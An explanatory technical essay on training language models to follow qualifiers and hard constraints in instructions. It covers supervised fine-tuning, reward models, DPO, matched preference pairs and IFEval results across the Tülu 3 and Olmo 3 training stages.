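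One explanation is that base models already connect requests with suitable answers, but give all those answers too low a probability to generate them. The base version of Llama 2 gave a higher probability to the right answer to a request than to an answer to some other request in 80.4% of cases. After ordinary fine-tuning the figure was 77.4%, so fine-tuning had not strengthened the connection.

This test can't show whether a model follows qualifiers, because the two answers usually concern different subjects and a model can pass by matching the subject alone. To show whether a base model connects answers with audiences, a test would have to compare an explanation written for a child with an encyclopaedic version of the same explanation.

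Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on a single kind of task. They trained one Llama 2 model on 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem of that title. It won about 23% of comparisons with the ordinary fine-tuned model, and it answered a question about the names of US states in prose. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which replied to almost everything with chess moves. A model trained on school maths problems gave sensible answers on other subjects but often ended them with four hash signs and a number, as the maths solutions did, even though the requests didn't call for that format.

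Very simple changes can get a base model to answer requests. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand, which made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew, changed the probabilities of 15 words and discouraged repetition. None of the rules depends on the request, yet the base version of Llama 2 with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model. So a base model can start answering requests without learning anything new about their qualifiers.

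In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested training on answers alone, which they call response tuning, with newer base models and human judges. For Llama 3.1 8B with LIMA's data, the judges called 82% of comparisons a tie, preferred the model trained on complete demonstrations in 13%, and preferred the model trained on answers alone in 5%. GPT-4, which had to pick a winner each time, chose the model trained on complete demonstrations in 60%.

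When An and colleagues examined the losing answers, they found that the winning model had often chosen a format better suited to the request. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to addressing qualifiers, and it suggests that seeing requests together with their answers helps a model follow qualifiers. However, the observation is informal, and they did not count broken conditions.

### Is later training only about style?

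Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in base training, and that later training, which they call alignment, teaches it which formats to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations, without preference training. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, which had preference training, in 65%.

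"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports a manual check of 50 of the model's answers. Six did not meet the requirements of the request, and the six had nothing obvious in common. With so few answers, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 25%. The requests were not chosen for their qualifiers, so a test with several conditions per request would probably have produced more failures.

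In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with versions tuned by supervised fine-tuning and, in some cases, preference training. At most positions in an answer, both versions ranked the same token first. Where they differed, the tokens were mostly stylistic, such as linking words and safety disclaimers, and the differences mattered most near the start of the answer. Hewitt and colleagues cite the paper as finding that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good answer.

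The remaining 22.3% of tokens can still include the ones that matter most for a qualifier. In the worked example, a tenth of the tokens separated an answer for a child from an answer for anyone. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about chess. A weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

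In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) object that such studies show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. One problem is that "knowledge" and "format" have no agreed definitions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace these terms with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model. The program includes whatever adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, compressed demonstrations or a small set of extra weights.

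For the base version of Olmo 3 7B, the best score on school maths took a program of about 5 million bits, while the best score on IFEval, the benchmark of hard constraints, took about 25 million bits, or roughly 3 megabytes. Both programs are tiny compared with the terabytes of text in base training, which supports the hypothesis. But hard constraints took five times as much added information as school maths, so getting the model to answer requests doesn't seem to be enough to make it follow them. The comparison is rough, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues may have missed shorter programs and the two scores measure different things.

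A network adapted from random starting weights met 26.6% of the conditions in IFEval. It had no language training beforehand, so its score shows that an answer can satisfy many of these conditions by accident.

If the hypothesis is right, a base model that can write for children should need few demonstrations to do so on request. But the fine-tuning data still has to include those demonstrations, so the hypothesis does not predict that ordinary fine-tuned models will respect qualifiers.

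### When a model obeys the qualifier and says less

A tuned model may also respect a qualifier and do the task worse because of it. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (April 2026), Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues added a ban to each of 40 ordinary requests, such as one to explain gradient descent. The bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the" and linking words such as "however", and two others combined the comma ban with another ban. A judge model then compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one.

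Comprehensiveness fell by between 14% and 48% on average across the eight bans, depending on the model and the judge. The models mostly obeyed the bans. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed most of them in at least 92% of its answers, though it avoided colons in only 66%. But when it had to avoid commas, its average answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the judge. The last two columns come from a smaller test with ten requests and two of the bans, on commas and on "the". The first of these columns shows how much of the unrestricted answer's length the tuned model kept when it had the ban from the start, and the second shows how much it kept when it wrote freely and then rewrote the answer to fit the ban.

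| Model | Change in comprehensiveness, base version | Change, tuned version | Length kept, ban from the start | Length kept, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.2% | −17.4% | 52% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5% | −25.9% | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7.1% | −48.1% | 13% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | −31.0% | not tested | not tested |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the mechanism a planning failure. They argue that tuning ties thorough answers to a narrow set of templates, with headings, lists and the usual punctuation. When a ban blocks the template, the model gives a short answer even though it could write a full one. The rewriting test supports this, at least for Llama and Mistral. But the test measured length, not quality, and its rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive that the original requests lacked.

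They also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the length of an answer from the tuned model's internal state just before it began to write. The probe explained between 51% and 93% of the variation in length, but failed completely on the two base models they tried. This fits a plan made in advance, but the bans themselves made the answers shorter, so a probe that merely detected a ban would also predict length quite well. In the base version of Qwen, the ban hardly changed the length, so such a probe would have had little to predict.

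The comparison with base models is convincing for Qwen, moderately convincing for Llama and weak for Mistral, whose base version also lost 11%. Base models also write poorer answers to begin with, so their answers have less room to get worse.

The study doesn't show which training stage causes this effect. Its main text describes instruction tuning as fine-tuning on demonstrations, "often followed by preference optimization", and does not list the stages for each model. Supervised fine-tuning alone could produce the effect, since thorough answers without commas must be very rare among demonstrations. Preference training could also produce it or make it worse.

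Scoring answers one at a time can hide the loss, because a short answer can look fine until it is compared with a longer one. When the judge rated Llama's answers individually, the bans seemed to lower quality by only 3.5% on average. When the same judge compared them side by side with the unrestricted answers, it found that comprehensiveness fell by 23.4%.

### Repairs within supervised fine-tuning

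One possible repair is to include the request's own tokens in the loss. Chatterjee and colleagues call their version Weighted Instruction Tuning. It multiplies the loss on request tokens by one weight and the loss on answer tokens by another, each between 0 and 1:

L = −(λₚ × Σ log p(request tokens) + λᵣ × Σ log p(answer tokens)) / N

N is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning sets λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1. With both set to 1, the model is trained on a demonstration as it would be on any other text in base training. Chatterjee and colleagues report that earlier work found this helps mainly when requests are long and answers short, or when there are few demonstrations.

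Researchers fine-tuned 525 models, using 35 combinations of weights on the request and the answer for each pairing of five base models and three datasets. The ordinary setting never gave the best average across their five benchmarks. For IFEval, which tests whether models follow hard constraints, the best weights averaged 0.48 on the request and 0.43 on the answer. For AlpacaEval, which measures the general quality of answers, they averaged 0.36 and 0.64. Following hard constraints therefore seems to benefit from more weight on the request and less on the answer than general quality does.

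Choosing the best weights for each model and dataset raised the average score by 6.55% relative to ordinary training. A developer should expect a smaller gain, because the best of 35 results will usually beat any single one partly by luck, and the weights were chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain. When Chatterjee and colleagues applied DPO to the models that had scored best after fine-tuning, those models still scored 2.44% higher than ordinary fine-tuned models given DPO.

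The added term trains the model to predict requests but contains no information about which answer suits which qualifier, so it isn't obvious why the method would help with qualifiers. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning lowers the probability a model gives to requests, and they suggest that this harms its comprehension of them. Training on requests alone, with no weight on the answers, also raised IFEval scores above the base model's in many cases. This fits the idea that the base model can already follow qualifiers, though IFEval can also reward side effects such as shorter answers.

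A more direct fix is to add demonstrations with more conditions in them. Zhou and colleagues found that an early version of LIMA could not reliably follow requests that specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. They added six demonstrations with such conditions, including a product page with three named sections. The new model did much better on a few test requests. It wrote a marketing plan with all five sections the user had listed, though the training data contained no marketing plans.

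Six demonstrations in about 1,000 are 0.6% of the data, less than the 2% in the worked example, and the model saw each one several times. A small share of the average loss therefore does not by itself prevent a model from learning a behavior, at least if the model is large and already has the ability. The evidence is thin, since Zhou and colleagues give two examples and no success rate. The earlier finding that IFEval scores depend more on the variety of requests than on the quality of each demonstration also supports this conclusion.

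Structure may also be unusually easy to learn, because the model can copy the section names from the request into the answer as headings. Writing for a six-year-old affects the choice of words and facts throughout the answer, and the request doesn't list which ones to use, so a model may need many more demonstrations to learn to write for a named audience.

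## What does a comparison teach that a demonstration does not?

Unlike a demonstration, a comparison can mark an encyclopaedic account of the moon landing as the worse of two answers for a six-year-old. How much the model learns about writing for a child depends on which answers are compared and who judges them.

### From rankings to a reward model

To train InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from their supervised models. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. The reward model learns only from the order. If a contractor ranks the version written for a child first, the data doesn't show whether they preferred it for its simple vocabulary, its length or its choice of facts.

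To turn an order into a score, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward r and that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose the child's version of the moon landing has a reward of 2.0 and the encyclopaedic version has 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so judges should prefer the child's version σ(1.5) ≈ 82% of the time. Two judges who each chose independently with that probability would agree on about 70% of such pairs, which is close to the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured among their contractors.

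The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer, which outputs one number in place of a probability for each token. It takes in the whole request and the whole answer. For each pair, its loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the request, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. With rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, a judge's vote for the child's version adds 0.20 to the loss and a vote for the encyclopaedic version adds 1.70. Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the judges' actual votes as likely as possible.

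The reward model also has to learn about qualifiers from data. If only a few rankings depend on the reader named in the instruction, a reward model can predict most rankings from the answers' general quality, much as a fine-tuned model can predict most tokens without using that detail. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted 72% of the choices of contractors whose rankings it had learned from, and 70% of the choices of other contractors. Those figures cover all kinds of differences between answers, so its accuracy on qualifiers could be higher or lower.

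### Raising the reward under a penalty

The language model then generates answers and the reward model scores them. Training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model it started from. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. An answer incurs a cost if the model now gives it a higher probability than the reference model did. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from producing a single high-scoring answer every time.

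This objective has an exact solution. For each request, the best possible model gives each answer the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r / β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best model, solve the equation for r and put the result back into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Training can't change the first part, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

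For the moon-landing request, suppose that 30% of the fine-tuned model's answers suit a child, that all of those have a reward 1 higher than the rest, and that β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of each suitable answer by exp(1 / 0.5) ≈ 7.39 relative to the others. The new share is

(0.30 × 7.39) / (0.30 × 7.39 + 0.70) ≈ 76%.

The increase stops at 76% because of the penalty. Going from 30% to 76% raises the average reward by 0.46 and the penalty by 0.22, for a net gain of 0.24. Going to 100% would raise the reward by 0.70 but the penalty by 0.60, for a net gain of only 0.10.

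The table repeats the calculation with other numbers.

| Suitable answers before | Reward advantage | β | Suitable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 | 69% |

Preference training changes how likely a model is to give answers it can already produce. It works best on a model that sometimes gets a qualifier in the instruction right. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often did so when given repeated attempts.

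If suitable answers are very rare, training has little to reweight. A smaller β, as in the last row of the table, lets the model move further from its starting point, but it also weakens the protection against errors in the reward model. Training can still reward only the answers that the model produces, and at 0.01% a suitable one turns up about once in 10,000 samples. The ranking step has the same problem. When 30% of answers are suitable, four samples include both suitable and unsuitable answers 75% of the time. At 0.01%, even nine samples include both for fewer than one request in 1,000, so the judge almost never has a suitable answer to choose.

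Repeating the process with the latest model as the new reference each time has a similar effect to lowering β. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would also raise 0.01% to 69%, if the rewards stayed accurate. Training on other requests may improve the model's answers to this one too, because the same parameters produce all its answers. The formula treats each request separately and describes the result of perfect training, so it shows what the objective favours but does not predict the results of actual training.

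The judge also has to notice the qualifier. If both versions earn the same reward, the share of suitable answers stays at 30% however long training lasts. A reward advantage of 1 means that judges prefer the child's version 73% of the time, and training then raises the share to 76%. If half the judges overlooked the intended reader and chose at random, the overall preference would fall to 62% and the reward advantage to 0.47, and the share after training would be 52%. If judges tended to favour the more detailed answer, the advantage would be negative, and training would make the model worse at writing for children.

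### DPO and its gradient

DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best model and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair have the same Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the loss for one pair:

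−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π / π_ref) as the reward. The implicit reward for an answer is therefore high if the model is more likely to give that answer than the reference model is.

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the model. Training moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)],

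where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that raises an answer's log-probability fastest. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer would use only the first term in the square brackets. DPO subtracts the corresponding term for the rejected answer, and this subtraction is what the comparison adds.

The factor in front gives a pair more weight when the model ranks its two answers in the wrong order. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the factor σ is 0.5. With β at 0.5, it drops to about 0.33 once the preferred answer has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved. If the probabilities move the other way, it rises to about 0.67. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could make the model's output degenerate.

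The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the preferred answer's probability halves while the rejected one's falls to an eighth, the loss still goes down, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid the encyclopaedic version without making it more likely to give the child's version in the data.

### Why the rest of the pair should match

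*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a request to write a story that ends with "The devil is in the details". Two separate samples from a model might be *Little Red Riding Hood* with the required ending and *Hansel and Gretel* without it. Labeling the first as better is correct, but the pair also teaches the model to prefer the first story's content to the second's. If the second answer were the same *Little Red Riding Hood* with a different last sentence, only the ending could explain the label.

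In DPO this follows from the arithmetic. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Until the two answers diverge, each token has the same context in both, so its contributions to the gradient cancel exactly. If two stories match up to their endings, only the endings affect the gradient. Matching tokens after a difference cancel only roughly, because their contexts differ. This matters for the moon-landing request, since an answer for a child and an answer for an adult diverge early. The two can match in topic, length and accuracy, but not in most of their words.

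Matching the two answers in a pair also addresses a weakness of the supervised loss, which averages over all tokens and so is hardly affected by the few that depend on the reader. The DPO loss for a pair starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69 however many tokens the answers share. If the answers differ only in suitability for a child, the model can lower the loss only by using that difference. The qualifier still has to determine which answer is preferred in enough of the pairs, because if it matters in 2% of them, the model learns something else from the other 98%.

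Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant differences with two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to produce a given number of a letter, such as 12 of the letter "a", in either case. The rejected answers were in lower case, and the correct answers were in capitals in one set of training pairs and in lower case in the other. Models trained on the set with capitals quickly learned to write capitals, but their counting improved more slowly than that of models trained on the lower-case set. In the second task, stories had to start and end with given sentences. Training on pairs with matching stories improved the model's accuracy, while training on pairs with different stories lowered it.

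The letter task is an extreme case, because the capitals always went with the correct answer. Among ordinary samples, irrelevant differences vary from pair to pair and should partly average out. Results on ordinary benchmarks are consistent with this. When Cheng and colleagues removed the matched pairs from their full method, its score fell by 2.6 points on IFEval's strict prompt-level measure and by 3.1 on FollowBench.

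### Building pairs around a qualifier

Cheng and colleagues build matched pairs by correcting failed answers. Two copies of a model, an actor and a refiner, first learn their roles from a stronger model's examples. The actor then answers a request several times, and the refiner judges each answer repeatedly and takes the majority verdict. When an answer fails, the refiner writes and judges several corrections, and keeps correcting them until one passes. The failed original and the successful correction form a pair for DPO, and the refiner trains on its own judgements and corrections. This cycle, which they describe as self-play, runs three times with 10,000 requests each time. The two answers in a pair score 0.90 on a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.85 for separate samples.

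Correction can also supply preferred answers for DPO that a model rarely produces in ordinary sampling. For example, a model might almost never write for a child unprompted, but be able to rewrite an unsuitable answer when someone points out the problem. DPO can then use the rewritten version as the preferred answer.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, start with a request and an answer that meets all its constraints. A language model then changes the request by adding, removing or revising constraints so that the answer no longer complies, and writes a new answer for the new request. Their 26 kinds of constraint include the target audience, so one request might ask for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old and the other for an explanation for an engineering student.

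Call the requests x₁ and x₂ and their answers y₁ and y₂. Zhang and colleagues train the model to prefer the two matching combinations to the two mismatched ones, with the probability

σ( r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁) ).

General quality cancels out of this expression. If y₁ is better written, and that adds 0.5 to its reward under either request, the 0.5 is added once and subtracted once. The model can get the comparison right only by using the relation between request and answer. With an ordinary pair, a model can instead learn to favour the child's version whoever the reader is.

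Training with ordinary DPO on both requests gives much of the same protection, since each answer is then preferred once and rejected once. The expression inside σ is the sum of the two DPO margins, and the only difference is that DPO applies a separate loss to each. Zhang and colleagues trained a DPO control on the same two pairs, and their method still did better overall. The algebra doesn't explain why, but it suggests that much of what the method teaches about qualifiers comes from the paired requests. The method needs about twice as much memory as DPO.

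Removing a constraint, one of the three ways of changing the request, looks unsound. An answer that meets every constraint in a list also meets any shorter version of that list, so the removal shouldn't make the answer fail. Zhang and colleagues had a model check the finished groups, which may have removed such cases, but they don't report how many.

A simpler variant changes the request only to obtain a bad answer. A model drops or loosens one condition and answers the changed request, and developers use that answer as the rejected one for the original. For example, if the original asks for a few sentences explaining the moon landing to a particular reader, the model might answer as if no reader had been specified. To get varied requests to start from, developers can give a model a short description of a person, such as a primary-school teacher preparing a lesson, and ask what that person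 might request. These persona-based instructions bring in subjects and readers that a fixed list of tasks would miss, though their conditions may still be ones that few users would set.

All these methods depend on correct labels. For conditions that code can check, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) has a model write a checking function for each constraint and counts an answer as good only if it passes all of them. Each function must score above 80% on six test cases, so it can get one wrong. The same model also writes the test cases.

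Soft constraints need a judge, and for many pairs of answers even people can't easily tell which is better. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test for judge models, annotators removed pairs in which both answers broke the same constraint to different degrees, and pairs in which the answers differed greatly in style or writing quality. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a model in use will often face the kinds of cases that were removed, such as two explanations that are both slightly too hard for a six-year-old.

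### Is judging easier than writing?

One argument for comparisons is that people can often recognise a good answer that they would struggle to write. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about models to explain why training a reward model and then generating new answers for it to score tends to work better than applying DPO directly to the same comparisons.

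In theory, training a language model against a reward model learned from comparisons should work no better than training it on the comparisons directly. The reward model contains no information about preferences beyond what was in the comparisons, and it may lose some. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same language model if training is perfect and the reward model and language model can represent equivalent sets of functions.

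They trained two versions of Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise text. One version used DPO on the original human comparisons. For the other, a reward model trained on those comparisons ranked 25 new answers per prompt, and DPO then used the best and worst of them. Both versions used the same optimiser, settings and number of training steps. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the version trained on new answers had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of data.

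Their explanation is that a good reward function can be simpler than a model that writes well, and that networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples. A rough rule about hard words and long sentences may be enough to judge whether a text suits a six-year-old. A model writing that text has to apply the rule at every token while also choosing facts and ordering them. Once training has found a simple reward function, it only needs to search among models that score well on it.

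If the argument is right, the advantage should disappear under certain conditions, and Swamy and colleagues tested two of them. For two-word summaries, which are barely harder to write than to judge, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It vanished when the reward was overlap with a reference summary, because a judge would need to know the reference text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The advantage should also disappear with unlimited comparisons, since the data would then determine what to write in every situation.

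Other explanations fit less well. A better-enforced KL penalty can't be the whole reason, because both versions used the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate new answers barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclusively rule out these explanations.

The argument is plausible for qualifiers, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments measured the overall quality of summaries, not the number of broken conditions. They also compared two kinds of preference training, so they don't directly show an advantage over demonstrations, although Swamy and colleagues expect a similar argument to apply to that comparison. The gap in difficulty between checking a qualifier and meeting it must also depend on the qualifier. The argument predicts a large benefit for a word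 limit, which is easy to check but hard to hit, and little benefit for a required closing sentence, which is about as easy to write as to check.

A single reward may fail to represent what people want. If some judges care most about simple words, others about accuracy and others about brevity, a majority can prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Reward models can also be wrong about unusual answers, and training hard for a high reward tends to lead the language model to answers that are scored too highly.

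The most direct objection is that models often misjudge whether an answer follows its instruction. Cheng and colleagues tested this with LLMBar, a set of answers, half of which follow their instructions. Llama 3 8B Instruct classified 53.8% of them correctly, barely better than guessing, and the 70-billion-parameter version classified 70.6% correctly. Training the smaller model as a refiner raised its accuracy to 68.3%, but it also favoured its own corrections. GPT-4o accepted 79.0% of the corrections from both the trained refiner and GPT-4o mini, while the refiner accepted 90.5% of its own and 71.0% of GPT-4o mini's.

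## How much do failures fall when preference training follows supervised tuning?

Preference training makes people and judge models rate a model's answers much higher, but it doesn't reliably stop the model from breaking hard constraints. In open models with scores for every training stage, DPO cut the failure rate by 31% in one case and raised it slightly in three others. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered the failure rate every time. Better demonstrations alone have produced gains at least as large.

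### InstructGPT in 2022

About 40 contractors produced InstructGPT's demonstrations, rankings and evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues used 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and about 31,000 for PPO. The PPO prompts all came from customers.

The contractors liked answers from the version of GPT-3 trained with PPO most, followed by those from the supervised version, then GPT-3 with a few examples placed before the request, and finally plain GPT-3.

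The contractors also rated the PPO models better than GPT-3 at attempting the right task and at meeting explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit. The paper charts these ratings, but its text gives only the direction of the difference from GPT-3. The text doesn't include percentages or the size of the PPO models' improvement over the supervised ones.

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Those figures combine the effects of both supervised tuning on demonstrations and preference training. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised model's 73.4% of the time, with a margin of error of two points.

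The 73.4% figure is better evidence about preference training, but it reflects everything the contractors cared about, including accuracy and tone, so it doesn't measure how many more constraints the model met.

The comparison is also between two separately trained models, not one model before and after PPO. The supervised model went through the demonstrations 16 times, and Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version by its reward-model score, so preference data had already influenced it. PPO started from a different model that had gone through the demonstrations twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The choice of starting model seemed to make little difference to PPO's results. The amount of training may matter more, since the PPO model used about 12 times as much computation in training as the supervised one and learned from many more prompts.

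Even after PPO, the largest model did worse when a request contained several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble with constraints that are hard for language models in general, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences. Ouyang and colleagues noticed these problems while using the model and did not measure how often they occurred.

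### Scores after each stage

More recent open projects have published IFEval scores for every stage. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 base model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues used the same order for Olmo 3's Instruct models, which answer directly, and its Think models, which write out their reasoning first. The Olmo 3 team also reported scores on IFBench, a more difficult test of hard constraints that the team treated as unseen.

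| Model | IFEval, after SFT | IFEval, after DPO | IFEval, after RL | IFBench, after SFT | IFBench, after DPO | IFBench, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | not given | not given | not given |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | not given | not given | not given |
| Tülu 3 405B | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | not given | not given | not given |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
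| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 83.7 | 82.3 | 89.0 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (longer RL) | 83.7 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |

The two projects tested their models with different settings, so the table is better for comparing stages of one model than for comparing Tülu with Olmo.

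DPO helped the smallest Tülu model most. Its failure rate on IFEval fell from 27.2% to 18.9%, or about 45 fewer failures on the benchmark's 541 prompts. The same stage reduced failures by about three prompts in the 70-billion-parameter model and about 14 in the 405-billion-parameter model.

In Olmo 3, DPO left the Instruct models' IFEval scores almost unchanged and lowered those of the Think models. Some of these changes are too small to interpret, because IFEval scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points when Ettinger and colleagues tested the same models repeatedly. They report two different scores for the 32-billion-parameter Think model after DPO, 82.3 in one place and 80.6 in another, but both are below its score after supervised fine-tuning. The Think models' IFBench scores also fell.

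The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model is an exception. DPO raised its IFBench score by 6.6 points, while its IFEval score stayed about the same. The model already passed almost 88% of IFEval before DPO, so that test had less room to show an improvement.

Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table. Programs that check constraints supplied the rewards for instruction following, and the training prompts included the types of constraint used in IFEval. This gives the stage an advantage on IFEval, but the IFBench scores suggest that at least part of the improvement carries over to other constraints. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model for 2,300 steps instead of 750 raised its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1.

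How much the training stages after supervised fine-tuning reduce failures varies, even on one benchmark within one family of models. From the end of supervised fine-tuning to the finished model, the failure rate on IFEval fell by 35%, 6% and 20% in the three Tülu models, from smallest to largest. In Olmo 3 it fell by between 9% and 62%.

General answer quality improved much more consistently than compliance with hard constraints. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model's win rate against a reference model from 26.3% to 49.6%, and the smaller Olmo Instruct model's from 21.8% to 43.3%. Neither model's IFEval score rose by more than half a point. A model can therefore have a large win rate and still break hard constraints almost as often as before, which is a good reason not to read InstructGPT's 73.4% as evidence about constraints.

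### New prompts and stronger judges

Some of these gains may come from the new data in each stage rather than from training on comparisons. In Tülu 3, prompts built around hard constraints made up about 3% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning and about 20% of the pool for DPO. Lambert and colleagues created more than 65,000 of these prompts by adding IFEval's types of constraint to older requests, and used them only for DPO and reinforcement learning.

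The smallest Tülu model might therefore have improved a lot from more supervised training on the new prompts. But the larger models also had many such prompts in their pool, and the 70-billion-parameter model gained only half a point. The three models' scores spanned almost ten points after supervised fine-tuning and about four after DPO. DPO seems to have helped the smallest model catch up more than it raised the limit for all three.

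A better judge is another possible explanation. Ettinger and colleagues partly tested this when they updated the method used to make preference pairs for an earlier model, OLMo 2. They replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with the newer GPT-4.1 and used newer models to write the answers. Training on the old pairs raised the supervised model's IFEval score from 83.2 to 84.5, while training the same supervised model on the new pairs instead lowered it to 80.8.

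They suspect that the newer models all wrote such good answers that the pairs had little contrast. Adding answers from weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one brought the score back to 82.3. This fits the idea that a judge needs answers that really differ in quality. It also suggests that a stronger judge won't be enough, since both the judge and the models writing the answers had improved.

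With the same starting model and algorithm, IFEval scores varied by almost six points depending on the preference data. One set of pairs, which matched each answer from a large model with one from a small model without using a judge, lowered the score to 78.6. The AlpacaEval score rose by at least 11 points in every case.

### The same answers, used in two ways

A fairer test of whether comparisons help is to give supervised training and DPO the same preferred answers. Ettinger and colleagues did this with a development version of the smaller Olmo Think model. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers, and Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. The researchers gave one copy of the Olmo model further supervised training on the preferred answers alone and trained another copy with DPO on the pairs.

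In a second experiment, the supervised model received DPO, reinforcement learning or both. The averages in the table cover ten benchmarks, including IFEval. Most test reasoning, maths, knowledge or code.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment:** supervised model | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| More supervised training on the preferred answers | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.2 |
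| **Second experiment:** supervised model | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 |

In the first experiment, training the model to copy the preferred answers lowered its average score, probably because it had already learned from better ones. Training it to compare those answers with bad ones raised the average, so the rejected answers must have supplied something that imitation lacked.

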